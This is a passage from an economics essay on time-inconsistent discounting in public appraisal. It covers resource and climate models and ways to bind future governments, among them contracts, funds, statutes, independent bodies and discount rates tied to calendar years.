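Economists have instead studied the problem in models of natural resources, where small yearly decisions can add up. Hepburn, Duncan and Papachristodoulou (2010), in *Behavioural Economics, Hyperbolic Discounting and Environmental Policy*, examine a planner who manages a renewable resource with a falling discount rate and does not foresee that later planners will revise the plan. They find that this planner can let the stock collapse without intending to.

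The proposed British schedule illustrates how restarting a schedule could reverse a decision. Suppose that leaving more fish in the sea raises the value of later catches by 2.8% a year. The government discounts the first thirty years at 3%, which is higher than that return, so it allows heavy fishing now. It discounts later years at only 2.5%, so it plans to protect the stock after year 30. Each time officials restart the schedule, they postpone protection until thirty years from that date.

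In many fisheries this would correct itself, because a smaller stock has more food per fish and grows faster. Once the return from conservation reaches 3%, the government has a reason to stop. Species that breed poorly when scarce are in more danger, because their growth can slow once the stock falls below a critical level. The return from conservation then falls just when the stock most needs protection.

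Larry Karp (2005), in *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting*, looks at governments that do foresee how their successors will respond to the stock of pollution they inherit. Each government chooses emissions for a short period, and Karp solves for an equilibrium, as in the stopping problems.

A government that anticipates its successors' decisions won't necessarily pollute less. It expects them to emit more than it would like, because they will be less patient than it is about trade-offs between years that are still distant today. If they respond to a larger stock of pollution by cutting emissions, extra pollution today has the side benefit of lowering later emissions, which weakens the case for cutting now. There can also be more than one equilibrium, so the result may depend on what governments expect of one another.

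Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski argue in *Consistent Climate Policies* (2018) that climate policy works partly as a commitment device. A government that wants to help people a century from now could save money for them, but any government in between can spend it. Lower emissions are harder to convert into spending, because carbon dioxide affects the climate for so long. In their model, this justifies a higher carbon price than discounting climate damage at the market return on capital would give.

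The extra value depends on how later governments respond. If one of them burns more fuel because the climate is cooler, it can undo some of the gain. But the argument suggests that the usual test, comparing a climate project with the return on ordinary investment, can be too strict when nobody can protect that investment from later governments.

### Contracts, funds, laws and independent bodies

A government that doubts its successors will keep to its plan can try to bind them with a contract. In the land sale, restarting the schedule makes selling in year 30 look £3.3 million better than waiting, so a penalty for early sale above that amount would keep the plan in place. If the government averaged our two citizens' valuations instead, the penalty would have to exceed £8.9 million.

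Whether the contract is a good idea again depends on why the rate falls. If nobody will learn anything before year 30, waiting is worth about £1.6 million more than selling, judged at the original schedule and in year-30 money, and this is the most the contract can gain. But if the town will learn by year 30 whether the rate is 2% or 3%, keeping the choice open is worth about £1.6 million more than being bound to wait. The contract prevents a reversal caused by a change of weights, but it also prevents a sensible response to news, and officials would find it hard to write one that did only the first.

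Setting money aside works better for known future costs. Britain's Energy Act 2008 requires the operators of new nuclear power stations to put funds in place for decommissioning. If a government had done the same for the old research reactor, with £100 million in a fund that could pay only for dismantling, postponing the work would not free that money for other uses. The main temptation to leave the work to the next government would disappear. But the fund could cause the opposite error, because officials would have little reason to delay dismantling even when a delay would be cheap and safe.

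Laws bind less firmly than contracts, at least in Britain, where any Parliament can repeal an earlier one's Acts. The Climate Change Act 2008 sets a long-term limit on emissions and requires governments to adopt five-year carbon budgets to meet it. A Conservative government tightened the limit to net zero in 2019, and in October 2025 the party, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the Act. A statute makes changing a plan slower and more visible, which may be enough to stop a reversal worth a few million pounds but not one that a new majority strongly wants.

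Independent bodies can help in a similar way. The Office for Budget Responsibility, created by an Act of 2011, examines and reports on the public finances, but ministers make the decisions. Even so, the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) notes criticism of the office's forecasts and supposed power. A body that checked long-term appraisals could not tell officials whose ethical view to adopt, but it could ask them to explain whether a plan had changed because of new evidence or only because they had started counting the years from a later date.

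The easiest way to stop a schedule from restarting automatically at each appraisal is to attach the rates to calendar years, as the withdrawn American schedule and the older French one did. Under a dated version of the British proposal, officials would use 3% until 2056, 2.5% until 2101 and 2.25% after that, regardless of when they made the appraisal. They would change the rates only in response to new evidence. The town would then wait for its £130 million as planned.

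Dated rates, however, treat similar projects differently depending on when they are proposed. A flood barrier with a £1 billion benefit a hundred years after it is proposed would be valued at £97 million if proposed in 2056, but £78 million if proposed in 2026. This is reasonable if growth is likely to be slower by 2056. But if the rate falls because citizens disagree, dated rates have the same drawback as Millner and Heal's changing weights, since impatient people lose influence merely because time has passed.
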